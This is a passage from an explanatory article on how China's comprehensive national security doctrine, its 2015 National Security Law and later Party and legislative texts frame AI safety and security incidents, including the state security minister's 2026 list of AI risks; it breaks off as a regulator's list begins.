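# How China's comprehensive national security concept frames AI incidents

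## What is China's comprehensive national security concept?

The comprehensive national security concept (总体国家安全观) is the doctrine that has guided China's security policy since Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, introduced it in 2014. Under the doctrine, national security covers the economy, culture, society, technology and the environment as well as territory and the armed forces, and the Party's hold on power ranks above the rest. The Chinese term is also translated as "holistic approach to national security", which is the official English version, and "overall national security outlook".

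The doctrine is relevant to artificial intelligence because officials can classify an AI incident in several ways. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's failure, misuse or uncontrolled action causes harm or nearly does. If an AI agent knocked out a power company's network, officials might treat the event as a product fault, an accident, a crime or a danger to the state. The terms they use for dangers to the state come mostly from a 2014 speech, a 2015 law and a 2025 white paper.

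### Xi's order of priorities

Xi set out the doctrine on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, which the Party leadership had decided to create the previous November. In the official English text, *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021), he told the commission that China's security problems covered more subjects, a wider range and a longer span of time than ever before. He ranked the people's security as the ultimate goal, political security as the fundamental task and economic security as the foundation. Military, cultural and public security were the means of guaranteeing these, and China would also promote international security.

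"Political security" means the safety of Communist Party rule, the socialist system and official ideology. It is ranked as the *genben* (根本), or "root", of national security, which means that Party rule is the foundation of national security and the people's security is its purpose.

The formula later included national interests. In *Ensure Absolute Party Leadership over National Security* (2021), from 17 April 2018, when he again spoke to the commission, Xi called the people's security the purpose, political security the foundation and the supremacy of national interests the guideline. He described the three as parts of an indivisible whole. His stated aim was a contented public, long-term stability for the country and a Party that "remains in power".

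Because the doctrine treats the people's security and the Party's as "indivisible," it has no procedure for weighing one against the other, even when the public would be safer knowing about an accident that embarrasses the authorities.

A week after the speech, the international relations scholar Shen (2014) wrote in *Framing China's National Security* that many people had expected the new commission to deal mainly with foreign threats, but that Xi had made clear the government would see domestic factors as the most substantial challenge for decades to come.

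### The National Security Law of 2015

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, turned the doctrine into law on 1 July 2015. DigiChina's English version, *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), comes from an academic translation project and is worth reading alongside China Daily's English version, *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), which appears on a Chinese official site.

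Article 2 defines national security as a condition in which the regime, sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, the people's welfare, sustainable economic and social development and "other major interests of the state" are relatively free from danger and from internal or external threats. The definition also includes the capability to maintain that condition. DigiChina's translation omits the word "relatively", which appears in the Chinese text (相对) and in China Daily's translation, and this makes the definition sound more absolute than it is.

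Article 2 covers domestic and foreign threats in a single phrase, 内外威胁 (literally "inside-outside threats"), so a harm can be a national security matter wherever it comes from. It can also be one without hostile intent, at least on the plain wording, because the article requires the absence of both threats and danger, and danger can arise without an enemy. A blackout could qualify whether saboteurs or faulty software caused it, provided it was serious enough to endanger one of the listed interests. Under the clause on capability, even a country that has suffered no harm can be insecure if it depends on technology that someone else could cut off.

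Article 3 repeats Xi's 2014 ranking almost word for word. Article 4 places national security work under Communist Party leadership, and Article 5 makes a "central leading body" (the commission) responsible for making strategy and coordinating major affairs. Article 8 requires officials to consider internal security together with external security, territorial security with citizens' security, and traditional security with non-traditional security.

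The law never mentions AI, but its articles on particular fields are more relevant to it. Article 24 calls for "independent and controllable" technology in strategic fields. Article 25 requires the state to keep core network technology, critical infrastructure and the data of important sectors secure and controllable. It also requires the state to prevent and punish attacks, intrusions, theft of secrets, and the spread of unlawful or harmful information online. Most Western laws would put hacking and forbidden speech in separate chapters, but Article 25 covers both in one sentence. This matters for AI because its main output is text and images.

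Article 29 directs the state to defuse "social contradictions" (社会矛盾), the official term for disputes among citizens or between citizens and the authorities. The state must also properly handle "sudden incidents" (突发事件) in public health, public order and other areas that affect national security and social stability. Chinese law defines a sudden incident as an unexpected event that causes or may cause serious social harm and calls for emergency measures. Article 29 therefore gives the law a clear basis for covering accidents that no hostile actor caused.

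Articles 55 to 58 set up a warning system. The state draws up response plans for every field, assesses risks regularly and issues alerts according to their severity. Local governments at county level and above must immediately report to the level above them any incident that harms national security or may soon do so, and they may skip levels if necessary. Under Article 59, the authorities conduct security reviews of foreign investment, key technologies, network products and services, certain construction projects and "other major affairs and activities" that affect or may affect national security.

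Under the crisis provisions, Articles 62 to 68, the response escalates with the severity of the event. When a major event endangers national security, central departments and the localities concerned start their emergency plans under the commission's direction. If the event is especially serious, the legislature or the State Council (the cabinet) can declare a state of emergency, and the responsible agencies may then restrict citizens' rights and impose extra duties on them. Article 66 requires these measures to fit the nature and extent of the harm, and where several would work, officials must choose the one that best protects people's rights. Article 67 requires accurate and prompt reporting, and requires the agencies in charge to release information about the crisis to the public in a unified way.

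The law does not define a "major" or an "especially grave" event. It specifies no number of deaths, sum of money or test of intent. Article 82 lets citizens complain about unlawful official conduct, but the law contains no procedure for contesting a decision that an event endangers national security. The commission and the ministries make that decision largely on their own.

The law is also a framework, and the statutes below it contain the detail. In 2024, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, counted more than 20 specialised security laws passed under its guidance, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, and over 110 other laws and regulations with security clauses. His article, *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, marked the doctrine's tenth anniversary and appeared in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal.

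### One word for safety and security

English speakers usually use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against people who mean harm. Chinese has one everyday word for both, *anquan* (安全), and the surrounding words narrow its meaning. In Foreign Languages Press' Chinese and English edition of *China's National Security in the New Era*, the white paper the government issued in May 2025, official translators chose between "safety" and "security" case by case.

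| Chinese phrase | English in the white paper | What the phrase covers |
|---|---|---|
| 政治安全 | political security | Party rule and the socialist system |
| 安全生产 | workplace safety | accidents at work |
| 食品药品安全 | food and drug safety | harmful or contaminated products |
| 粮食安全 | food security | having enough grain |
| 核安全 | nuclear safety and security | accidents, and theft or attack |
| 人工智能安全 | AI safety and security | accidents, misuse and threats to the state |

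English translations sometimes differ. For the grain supply provisions in Article 22 of the 2015 law, DigiChina uses "food security" and China Daily uses "grain safety", which an English reader could mistake for a rule about contamination.

With AI, the ambiguity is harder to resolve from context. The phrase 人工智能安全 can refer to a model that gives dangerous medical advice, a thief who copies the model, or a foreign intelligence service that uses it to spread propaganda. When a Chinese official endorses "AI safety" in an English text, foreign readers may think the commitment covers only accidents when the official meant something broader. They can just as easily make the opposite mistake, because a translator may choose "AI security" even if the original author wasn't thinking of an enemy. The harms an official names are a better guide to the intended meaning than the choice of "safety" or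 "security".

Chinese officials can still tell an accident from an attack. The 15th Five-Year Plan, the government's programme for 2026 to 2030, treats national security and public safety in a single part. In the English version carried by WKO, Austria's economic chamber, one chapter of that part includes a pledge to crack down on infiltration and subversion by "hostile forces", the official term for foreign or domestic actors whom the authorities accuse of working against Party rule. A separate chapter covers drug testing, mine safety and disaster relief.

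### Who does what

The 2015 law mentions few agencies by name. In practice these six matter most for AI:

- The Central National Security Commission, which Xi chairs, sets strategy, coordinates the ministries and directs the response to major security events.
- The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is the civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service.
- The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and handles ordinary crime as well as threats to public order.
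- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content, data and generative AI.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises telecommunications networks and sets policy for the manufacturing and software industries.
- TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes the technical standards for cybersecurity and many of those for AI.

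Article 42 allows both state security organs and the police to gather intelligence, investigate, detain, question and arrest in national security cases. The CAC and the industry ministry work mostly through licences, inspections and orders to companies. Article 52 links the two groups by requiring every state department to pass upwards any information touching on national security that it comes across in its own work, so a matter that begins with an industry regulator can reach the security organs.

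The commission publishes very little about its decisions. Jin (2015), a Chinese scholar writing soon after its creation, listed its duties as building a legal system for state security, setting principles and policies, carrying out strategy and resolving major problems. Chen credits it with turning a scattered and slow system into a centralised and efficient one, and cites Party regulations that specify who leads security work and who carries it out. Chen is a minister assessing a body headed by his own superior, but the centralisation is clear from the law.

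### From eleven domains to twenty

Xi's 2014 speech named 11 fields of security: political, homeland, military, economic, cultural, social, scientific and technological, information, ecological, resource and nuclear. By the May 2025 white paper, the list had grown to 20. Legarda and Drinhausen (2025), in *China Security and Risk Tracker*, published by the Berlin think tank MERICS, found that China had added four of these since 2022: finance, food, data and AI. The other additions were overseas interests, space, the deep sea, the polar regions and biology.

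The number of named domains somewhat exaggerates the concept's growth. The 2015 law already had articles on financial risk, grain supply, outer space, the seabed, the polar regions and Chinese interests abroad, and Article 25 already covered data. In later years, the government largely promoted existing tasks to named domains, which raises their rank and obliges officials to study and plan for them. Biology and AI are the two domains with no article of their own in the law.

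The list can still be extended. Article 34 requires the state to keep improving its security tasks to meet the needs of economic and social development. Chen describes the doctrine as an open theoretical system that grows with practice, and it has continued to grow. *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan*, by the research firm China Policy, summarises a recent article by Chen Xiangyang, a researcher at a state think tank with ties to the MSS. Chen Xiangyang's framework has ten newly designated domains, including AI and, for the first time, "low-altitude security", which concerns the airspace that drones use.

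The 2025 white paper was Beijing's first devoted to national security. It calls political security the "lifeline" of national security and says the government plans every other domain from the standpoint of political security. It says officials must stop non-political risks from turning into political ones. The English text calls for blocking the pathways by which risks spread between domains, and the Chinese text describes this spread as "cross-infection" (交叉感染).

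Foreign pressure now features more prominently than Shen found it did in the 2014 speech. The government accuses "anti-China forces in the West" of infiltration, sabotage and trying to encircle China, and Legarda and Drinhausen conclude that the international environment is now the source of some of Beijing's biggest challenges. Beijing still worries about domestic problems, above all that slower economic growth could unsettle society.

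The Chinese government's white paper says that AI, quantum technology and biotechnology bring unpredictable risks to national security and social stability, and that they have advanced faster than the means of governing them. It reports that China has built a system for regulating and assessing AI safety and security, and promises faster legislation on AI, biotechnology and autonomous driving. But it also insists on growth. The English edition says "stagnation leads to insecurity", while the Chinese is stronger and calls a failure to develop the greatest insecurity of all (不发展是最大的不安全). An official who took the white paper seriously therefore could not simply shut down every technology that looked risky.

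The government also writes that China opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" (安全泛化) and pursues neither over-securitization nor absolute security. Officials securitize an issue when they present it as a security threat to justify exceptional measures. Much of this language is aimed at Washington, since elsewhere in the white paper the government accuses certain countries of waging tariff, trade and technology wars in the name of security. In one passage, though, the government discusses China's own doctrine and answers its critics.

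### Does the definition cover everything?

Cheung (2015) made this criticism five weeks after the law passed, writing in *The Metastasis of "National Security" in China* that it was "difficult to conceive of any area in modern Chinese life" that the definition left out. Cheung, a member of the Progressive Lawyers' Group in Hong Kong, thought the law could justify state interference in online debate, the short-selling of shares and the import of Japanese cartoons. Officials had just threatened to investigate "malicious" short-sellers after a fall in the Shanghai market. Cheung's deeper complaint was about predictability. Chinese rights lawyers had worked on a tacit understanding that they could operate more or less freely if they avoided certain risky subjects, and the open-ended definition removed that understanding.

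The MERICS event summary *Xi's "Comprehensive National Security" Framework*, written before Xi's third term as Party leader, calls the trend the "securitization of everything." It attributes this partly to the doctrine, which primes officials and citizens to be constantly alert for threats.

Chinese officials defend the concept by arguing that modern risks are connected. Xi told the commission in 2018 to keep internal and external risks from "interacting, combining and accumulating", and the white paper adds that development problems can become security risks and that weak security can hold back development. This argument has some merit. If a bank fails, its depositors may protest, turning a local financial problem into one of public order. A government that watched only its borders would notice this late. The government also says that its measures are narrow in practice. By its account,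 data security reviews, for instance, cover only activities that affect or may affect national security and do not interfere with the normal flow of business data.

That last assurance is circular, because the scope of the reviews depends on the definition in dispute. The argument from connection is sound, but it supports less than the law provides. It gives ministries a good reason to share information and plan together, but the white paper does not address whether it also justifies emergency powers or broad discretion over which events count as "major".

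The definition sets almost no limit on the state, but it gives officials some guidance because political security outranks every other domain. Cheung overstates the case in calling it so broad as to be "effectively meaningless". The law's breadth lets officials call almost any serious failure a matter of national security, but it does not require them to. Officials can also place an accident within national security without treating it as a threat. They mostly seem content to count industrial accidents, punish the negligent and tighten the rules. The Foreign Languages Press edition of the white paper, for example, reports 21,800 workplace safety incidents in 2024, 11 percent fewer than the year before, and presents better supervision and accountability as the remedy, with no mention of enemies.

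## When did AI become a national security matter in China?

Party leaders made AI a national security matter in stages. Xi did not include it among the 11 fields of security he listed in 2014, and the 2015 National Security Law has no article on it. Xi publicly linked AI with national security in October 2018, the Politburo named AI security as an area of its own in November 2021, and the Central National Security Commission took up the subject in May 2023. The best-known step came in July 2024, when the Party issued a decision whose national security section included a new instruction to build a regulatory system for AI safety.

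### Which texts bind

Laws bind companies and citizens, and regulators can punish those who break them, while Party decisions direct officials. The CPC Central Committee's *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024) made Party committees at every level responsible for carrying out the leadership's decisions and demanded "full compliance with its orders and prohibitions". Regulators cannot fine a company for ignoring such a decision until ministries turn it into rules. Speeches and Party newspaper essays only signal what the leaders want officials to notice.

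Three of the steps were study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's top body of about two dozen officials. An expert gives a lecture, the members discuss it and Xi makes a speech. The Politburo holds these sessions roughly every six weeks, on all kinds of subjects, according to the translator's notes to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. A single session on AI is therefore weaker evidence of alarm than it may look from abroad.

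| Date | Body and text | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2018 | Politburo study session | signals |
| 18 November 2021 | Politburo meeting on the National Security Strategy | directs |
| 30 May 2023 | National Security Commission meeting | directs |
| July 2024 | Central Committee, Third Plenum decision | directs |
| 25 April 2025 | Politburo study session | signals |
| 28 October 2025 | Legislature's Standing Committee, Cybersecurity Law amendment | binds |
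| Early 2026 | Politburo study session | signals |
| March 2026 | National People's Congress, 15th Five-Year Plan | directs |

### From a speech to the security agenda, 2018 to 2023

In October 2018, Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured the Politburo on AI. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the state media account, Xi then told the Politburo to "strengthen the analysis and prevention of potential risks in the development of AI", to safeguard the people's interests and national security, and to ensure that AI was "secure, reliable, and controllable". This was one sentence near the end of a long speech about growth. Xi spent far more time on basic research, industrial upgrading and keeping core AI technologies in Chinese hands.

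"Controllable" could mean that people can control the system, or that China controls the technology without depending on foreign suppliers. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, argues that when senior leaders used the slogan in those years, the context pointed to national security and sovereign control rather than technical safety. The rest of the 2018 speech supports this reading. Gao himself was worried about technical safety by 2021, when he co-wrote a paper warning that a self-improving general AI would end in catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures.

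In November 2021 AI appeared in a text about security, the readout of a Politburo meeting that reviewed the National Security Strategy for 2021–2025. The 2018 speech had been about AI itself. According to Neican's *Politburo meeting* (2021), a translation of the readout, the members called for faster improvement in governing "biosecurity, cyber security, data security and artificial intelligence security". AI came last in the list, in a sentence that began with controlling the coronavirus epidemic, and the members put political security ahead of everything else. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *中共中央政治局召开会议* (2021), has the term 人工智能安全 (AI security), which the Central Committee used again in 2024. AI security was now on the agenda, though the readout contains no explanation of what it covered.

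The National Security Commission, which directs the response when a major event endangers national security, met on 30 May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023) reports that the commission told officials to protect political security, meaning the safety of Party rule, and to improve the "security governance" of online data and AI. The body, the wording and the topics it was grouped with had all changed since 2021, when the Politburo mentioned AI together with disease control.

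AP's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for beefed-up national security measures* (2023) led with AI, which overstates its share of the meeting, since AI takes up only half a sentence in Xinhua's English account. The commission gave more attention to preparing for "worst-case and extreme-case scenarios" and adopted a document on a national system for monitoring security risks and warning of them early. That system was for national security in general, but Xi and state planners later applied the same idea to AI.

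### The Third Plenum decision of July 2024

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about once every five years. The committee promised to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan suggests translating the Chinese (建立人工智能安全监管制度) more directly as "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system".

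The sentence is in Part XIII, on modernizing China's national security system and capacity, which the committee opened by telling officials to apply the comprehensive national security concept in full. This placement made AI safety one of the tasks by which the Party protects the state, rather than a condition of developing the industry well, as it would have been in the technology chapters. It also gave officials responsible for security and emergencies a claim to take part in that work.

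Within Part XIII, though, the committee put AI in item 51, on public safety, alongside major public emergencies, disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, biosafety and cybersecurity. It could have put AI in item 52, on social order and grassroots control, or item 53, on foreign sanctions and interference. Sheehan concludes that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics.

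The CPC Central Committee's *中共中央關於進一步全面深化改革* (2024, bilingual text) deals with chatbot content separately, in item 40 on managing the internet, which mentions generative AI alongside online public opinion and the protection of minors. An analyst whom China Media Project interviewed soon afterwards called the decision the first text at so high a level to refer directly to AI safety in the sense of public safety rather than content safety. That is compatible with the earlier mentions, because the Politburo had used the term in 2021 without defining it.

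So the layout of the decision favours treating an AI failure as an accident, within a part of the text about national security. This evidence is only suggestive, because the committee mentioned AI in the same sentence as cybersecurity, which is largely about attackers, and did not list the risks it meant.

Official commentaries on the decision emphasised different issues. Sheehan found that the explainer issued with it covered employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, while a later article in *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, dealt with the safety and controllability of large general-purpose models. A Party study guide was firmer than either. According to *AI Safety in China* (2025), by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, the guide said that safety must not be sacrificed for development and urged officials to act before harm occurs.

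TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published an AI Safety Governance Framework that September. It has no legal force, and the China Media Project researcher Alex Colville described it as a roadmap or "even a wishlist".

### 2025: a warning and a law

At the Politburo's second study session on AI, on 25 April 2025, Xi said that the technology brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunity. He called for systems of "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response", in CSET's translation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* rated this among the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document up to then. The 2018 speech had contained only a general wish to prevent risks, and the 2024 decision had only promised a system.

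Xi also used "controllable" in both senses. He wanted AI hardware and basic software that were "autonomously controllable" (自主可控), meaning free of foreign dependence, and separately wanted AI itself to be safe, reliable and controllable. He did not say what kind of emergency the response system was for.

The Standing Committee of China's legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes the statute as a fundamental national security law. The proposal to cover AI came up during the amendment process. According to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, the legislature explained that some committee members, local governments and members of the public had asked for a response to the rapid spread of AI.

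The reporter 金 (2026), in *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*, gives the wording of the new Article 20. Under it, the state:

- supports basic research and key technologies such as algorithms;
- builds up training data and computing power;
- improves ethical norms;
- strengthens risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision;
- promotes the use and healthy development of AI.

The law also supports using AI to improve cybersecurity. Three of the five points promote the industry, and only the fourth deals directly with safety. The law keeps monitoring from Xi's April speech but leaves out emergency response.

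Article 20 is binding law, but the state is the subject of every verb, so AI developers have no duty under it that they could breach. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) notes that the same amendment raised fines and widened the law's reach abroad, but the fines are for breaches of cybersecurity obligations. *智启新潮护安澜* (2026), published in 中国网信杂志, the magazine of the regulator (the CAC), credits Article 20 with setting out a basic framework for AI safety and development in statute for the first time.

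The rules that constrain AI companies day to day are older and rank below statute. The CAC first regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, then in July 2023 issued interim measures on generative AI with other departments, requiring developers of public chatbots and image generators to register. By the end of June 2026, according to the CAC's magazine, 988 generative AI services had completed the full filing and another 598 applications or functions had registered. Companies must pass a safety assessment first, and Concordia AI's review of 2024 says the tests centre on content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. China's most enforceable "AI safety" rules therefore had little to do with the disasters that the Central Committee had mentioned alongside AI in 2024.

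### 2026: loss of control and the Five-Year Plan

Xi returned to the subject at a Politburo study session early in 2026, shortly before visiting a Beijing technology park in February. The CAC's magazine quotes him as again calling for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and saying officials should prepare for "new types of risk" such as loss of control of technology (技术失控), ethical failures and the abuse of data. Loss of control here is hard to confuse with the separate fear of dependence on foreign suppliers. The quoted sentence is about technology in general and doesn't contain the word AI, although the magazine presents it as guidance on AI.

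The National People's Congress approved the 15th Five-Year Plan in March. Five-year plans influence budgets, regulatory agendas and officials' incentives, though they are not statutes. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) found that the plan calls for managing risk over AI's full life cycle, with safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response. This closely follows Xi's words of April 2025, so what he had signalled became an instruction to the bureaucracy within a year. The previous plan also had a brief line on AI safety technology, which Concordia AI's text mentions, although its headline says AI safety has entered a five-year plan "for the first time".

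The planners gave data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches as examples of risk. They did not include loss of control, which Xi had raised only weeks earlier. They mentioned AI's effect on jobs more often, and wanted the government to monitor the labour market and help people whose work AI changes. Concordia AI thinks a short list of risks is sensible in a document meant to last five years. The short list also lets ministries decide which failures the emergency systems are for.

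The new five-year plan mentions AI far more often than its predecessor. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions, up from six in the 2021 plan. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* also gives 52 for the new plan, but 11 for the old one. Much of the increase concerns industry. Another *Forum* contributor, Paul Triolo, called the technology agenda more "security-driven" than the last, meaning that it aims to withstand American export controls on chips. Working on AI security in this sense means trying to get more AI built in China.

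China still had no general AI law in March 2026. The State Council had listed one as under preparation in 2024, but the legislature's Standing Committee now promised only to strengthen "legislative research". Concordia AI expected lawmakers to keep adding AI provisions to existing statutes.

### Security and development as a pair

At nearly every step, the leaders mentioned development alongside security. The Politburo wanted a "dynamic balance" between them in 2021, the commission wanted their "deep integration" in 2023, and the Central Committee wanted each to reinforce the other in 2024. In October 2025, the Central Committee's Fourth Plenum made coordinating the two a principle for the whole of the new plan period. A *People's Daily* essay of June 2026 pairs them in its title, *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026), roughly "Safeguard the high-quality development of AI with high-level security".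 It opens by calling AI a key variable in national security, then quotes Xi's sentence from 2018.

The formula is vague about conflicts between the two aims. A regulator could cite the 2024 study guide to justify withdrawing a faulty system, while a ministry could try to keep it running by citing the white paper's line on the danger of failing to develop, which Sheehan describes as a long-standing Party phrase. Calling AI a national security matter gave officials grounds for both stricter control and faster growth, and none of these texts contains a rule for choosing between them after an accident.

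## Which AI dangers do Chinese security officials name?

Chinese security officials mostly name dangers from foreign actors, such as propaganda by hostile forces, cyberattacks on infrastructure, spying and American technology controls. China's regulators name some of the same dangers but pay more attention to faults in AI systems themselves, including the risk that people lose control of them.

The fullest statement from the security side is an article that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in the CAC's magazine on 13 September 2026. Caixin gives its title as 《全面筑牢人工智能安全屏障 推动人工智能健康有序发展》, roughly "Build a full security barrier for AI and promote its healthy, orderly development". Bloomberg called it one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI so far, though it is not binding (*China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability*, carried by Business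 Standard, 2026).

Chen begins with the comprehensive national security concept, which he tells officials to apply without wavering. He then lists eight points from Xi's statements on AI. In Cowhig's (2026) English translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, the first point is that AI is a strategic industry, and the second is that innovation is the main driving force and security is the baseline. Chen discusses the risks only after arguing for growth.

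### Chen's six risks

The six risks, as they appear in the Chinese text of Chen's article, differ in whether anyone is to blame.

| Risk | Whom Chen blames | Harm he describes |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives | Political rumours, incitement, a threat to the system and its ideology |
| Cyber attack and defence | "Some countries" and organisations | Danger to critical information infrastructure |
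| Espionage and leaks | Foreign intelligence agencies, careless Chinese users, flawed open-source tools | Loss of state data, trade secrets and personal information |
| Technological monopoly | "Relevant countries" | Blocked access to technology, divided supply chains |
| Social governance | Nobody | Bias, misuse of personal data, unclear responsibility, outdated laws |
| Warfare | Nobody directly | Military advantage for whoever has the better algorithms |

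Chen introduces the political risk by noting that more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026, and that the models were processing over 140 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. He writes that hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and pictures, and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. He calls this public-opinion warfare and "cognitive warfare", meaning an attempt to change how a population thinks. He says it harms China's "political security, institutional security and ideological security", all of which concern Party rule. He cites no particular campaign, and he does not discuss chatbots that invent political falsehoods without anyone intending it, which is a common failure of these systems.

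Chen's discussion of espionage shows that the MSS is also concerned about leaks that don't involve spies. He writes that foreign agencies collect secrets with AI-driven web crawlers, data mining and profiling, but that some Chinese users also put sensitive information into foreign AI products because they know too little about security. He says this has caused large-scale leaks. He also criticises OpenClaw, an open-source agent (a program that carries out tasks on a user's computer) nicknamed "the lobster" in China, for structural problems that expose users' data and let outsiders operate their devices.

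In describing the monopoly risk, Chen complains that countries with a lead in theory, model design and computing power use export blacklists, technical standards and closed-source products to hold others back in the name of "safeguarding national security". The white paper makes a similar complaint about countries that overstretch the concept of national security. The minister uses "AI security" broadly enough to include a foreign government's trade policy alongside malware, even though the policy involves no AI failure.

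Chen comes closest to describing accidents when he discusses social governance. He mentions opaque algorithms, automated decisions for which it is hard to hold anyone responsible, laws that lag behind the technology, and data poisoning, which is the corruption of the data a model learns from. Poisoning is usually deliberate, but Chen doesn't attribute it to an enemy or anyone else, and he describes the result as worse social bias, not sabotage.

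He argues that AI has moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. He describes a competition that China has to win, so the danger is falling behind.

Bloomberg's reporters concluded that Chen sees AI risk mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry between great powers. That fits most of the list, though not the social governance item or the careless users. The most striking omission from the six risks is an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people running it, although Xi had told officials earlier in the year to prepare for loss of control of technology.

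Chen's remedies are broader than his list of culprits. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wants closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews and a supervision platform that monitors AI risks and gives early warning. He also wants more research on chips and basic software, and faster work on laws for AI research, development, use and oversight. His call for faster lawmaking goes further than the legislature, which in March promised only to study legislation. A monitoring platform could detect accidents as well as attacks, so it would be useful to regulators even if they disagreed with Chen about the source of the danger.

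Chen's remedies do not include slowing AI development. His article appeared the day after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI's capabilities were outpacing its safeguards and proposed coordination among companies and democracies. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Beijing had dismissed the American appeals. According to the Bloomberg report, Chen did not mention them, and there was no sign that the timing was coordinated.

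### Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber

In describing his second risk, Chen named two foreign models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He presented them as marking a new stage in which AI makes it much more efficient to find software flaws, write malware and turn the results into weapons. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) notes that Chen gave no example of an attack. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) states that he did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

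Chen attributes the models to American technology companies, but he attributes the ability to attack to "some countries and organisations", which he says can now find flaws in bulk, link them into a route through a network and complete complex hacking tasks. He says this poses serious risks and hidden dangers (风险隐患) to China's critical information infrastructure, the networks in fields such as energy, finance and transport that receive special protection under Chinese law. The term "hidden dangers" refers to dangers that have not yet caused harm.

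Chen's restraint here is probably deliberate, because he has made direct accusations before. In September 2025 he wrote that certain countries, together "the world's largest 'hacker empire'", were systematically attacking this same infrastructure (Jiang, 2025, *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*). A year later he described what two American products had made possible but accused no country. Still, if an AI-assisted attack did hit a Chinese power company, officials could cite the 2026 article as an earlier warning.

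Western governments share the underlying worry. Martin reports that the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries warned in June 2026 that advanced models could reshape cyber operations within months. Reports of software flaws had since reached record levels, but cyberattacks had not risen in proportion. Chen's account of who has the capability is also incomplete. Days before his article appeared, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to search for vulnerabilities and had found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Chen did not discuss China's own offensive use of AI.

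### How the ministry's warnings have changed

Chen was already worried about AI in 2023, when he wrote an article about the dangers of the internet for the CAC's magazine. According to Liu's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*, Chen warned of cyberattacks, data leaks, disinformation and AI-driven cognitive warfare, and considered online rumours the most prevalent hazard.

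The MSS published an article about AI on the messaging app WeChat in November 2023. Cai, a reporter for the *South China Morning Post*, wrote that the ministry named data leaks, cyberattacks, data manipulation, and effects on the economy and the military, and that it expected AI to fundamentally change the national security landscape in the near future. According to *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Akin, the ministry proposed better laws, global governance and a more modern security system. The ministry had therefore named much of the 2026 list within a year of ChatGPT's release.

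In his September 2025 article, Chen returned to cybersecurity in general. He called the suppression of China's technology industry and international cooperation the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity, and warned of political infiltration, espionage and terrorism. He mentioned AI mainly as background, as the technology behind a new industrial revolution. He also wrote that the essence of cybersecurity "lies in confrontation", a definition that helps explain his ministry's outlook. An accident involves no confrontation, so it hardly counts as a cybersecurity problem under that definition.

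Chen's next major article appeared in *Qiushi* on 15 April 2026. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists his six categories of threat:

- foreign-backed subversion
- coercion by hegemonic powers
- separatism
- terrorism
- espionage
- the technology contest between great powers

Chen discussed AI in connection with the Iran conflict, where he saw it being used for intelligence, decision support, target recognition, combat and cognitive warfare. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) interpreted military AI as the article's main AI concern. Five months later, Chen listed almost the same military functions when describing his sixth AI risk.

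The September 2026 article differs from these texts in several ways. Chen ranked dangers to political security first, as the doctrine requires, whereas the ministry's 2023 list, according to press accounts, centred on data and cyberattacks. He named specific commercial models and also discussed Chinese users, a popular open-source tool and failures of social governance, all of which can pose risks without a foreign enemy. His six dangers did not include terrorism, which he had stressed in 2025 and again in April. The ministry's view of AI had become broader and more specific, but most of the additions still fit its usual work.

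### The regulators' lists

On 1 September 2026, twelve days before Chen's article, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five main security risks posed by AI at a press conference. 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) carried the full list.

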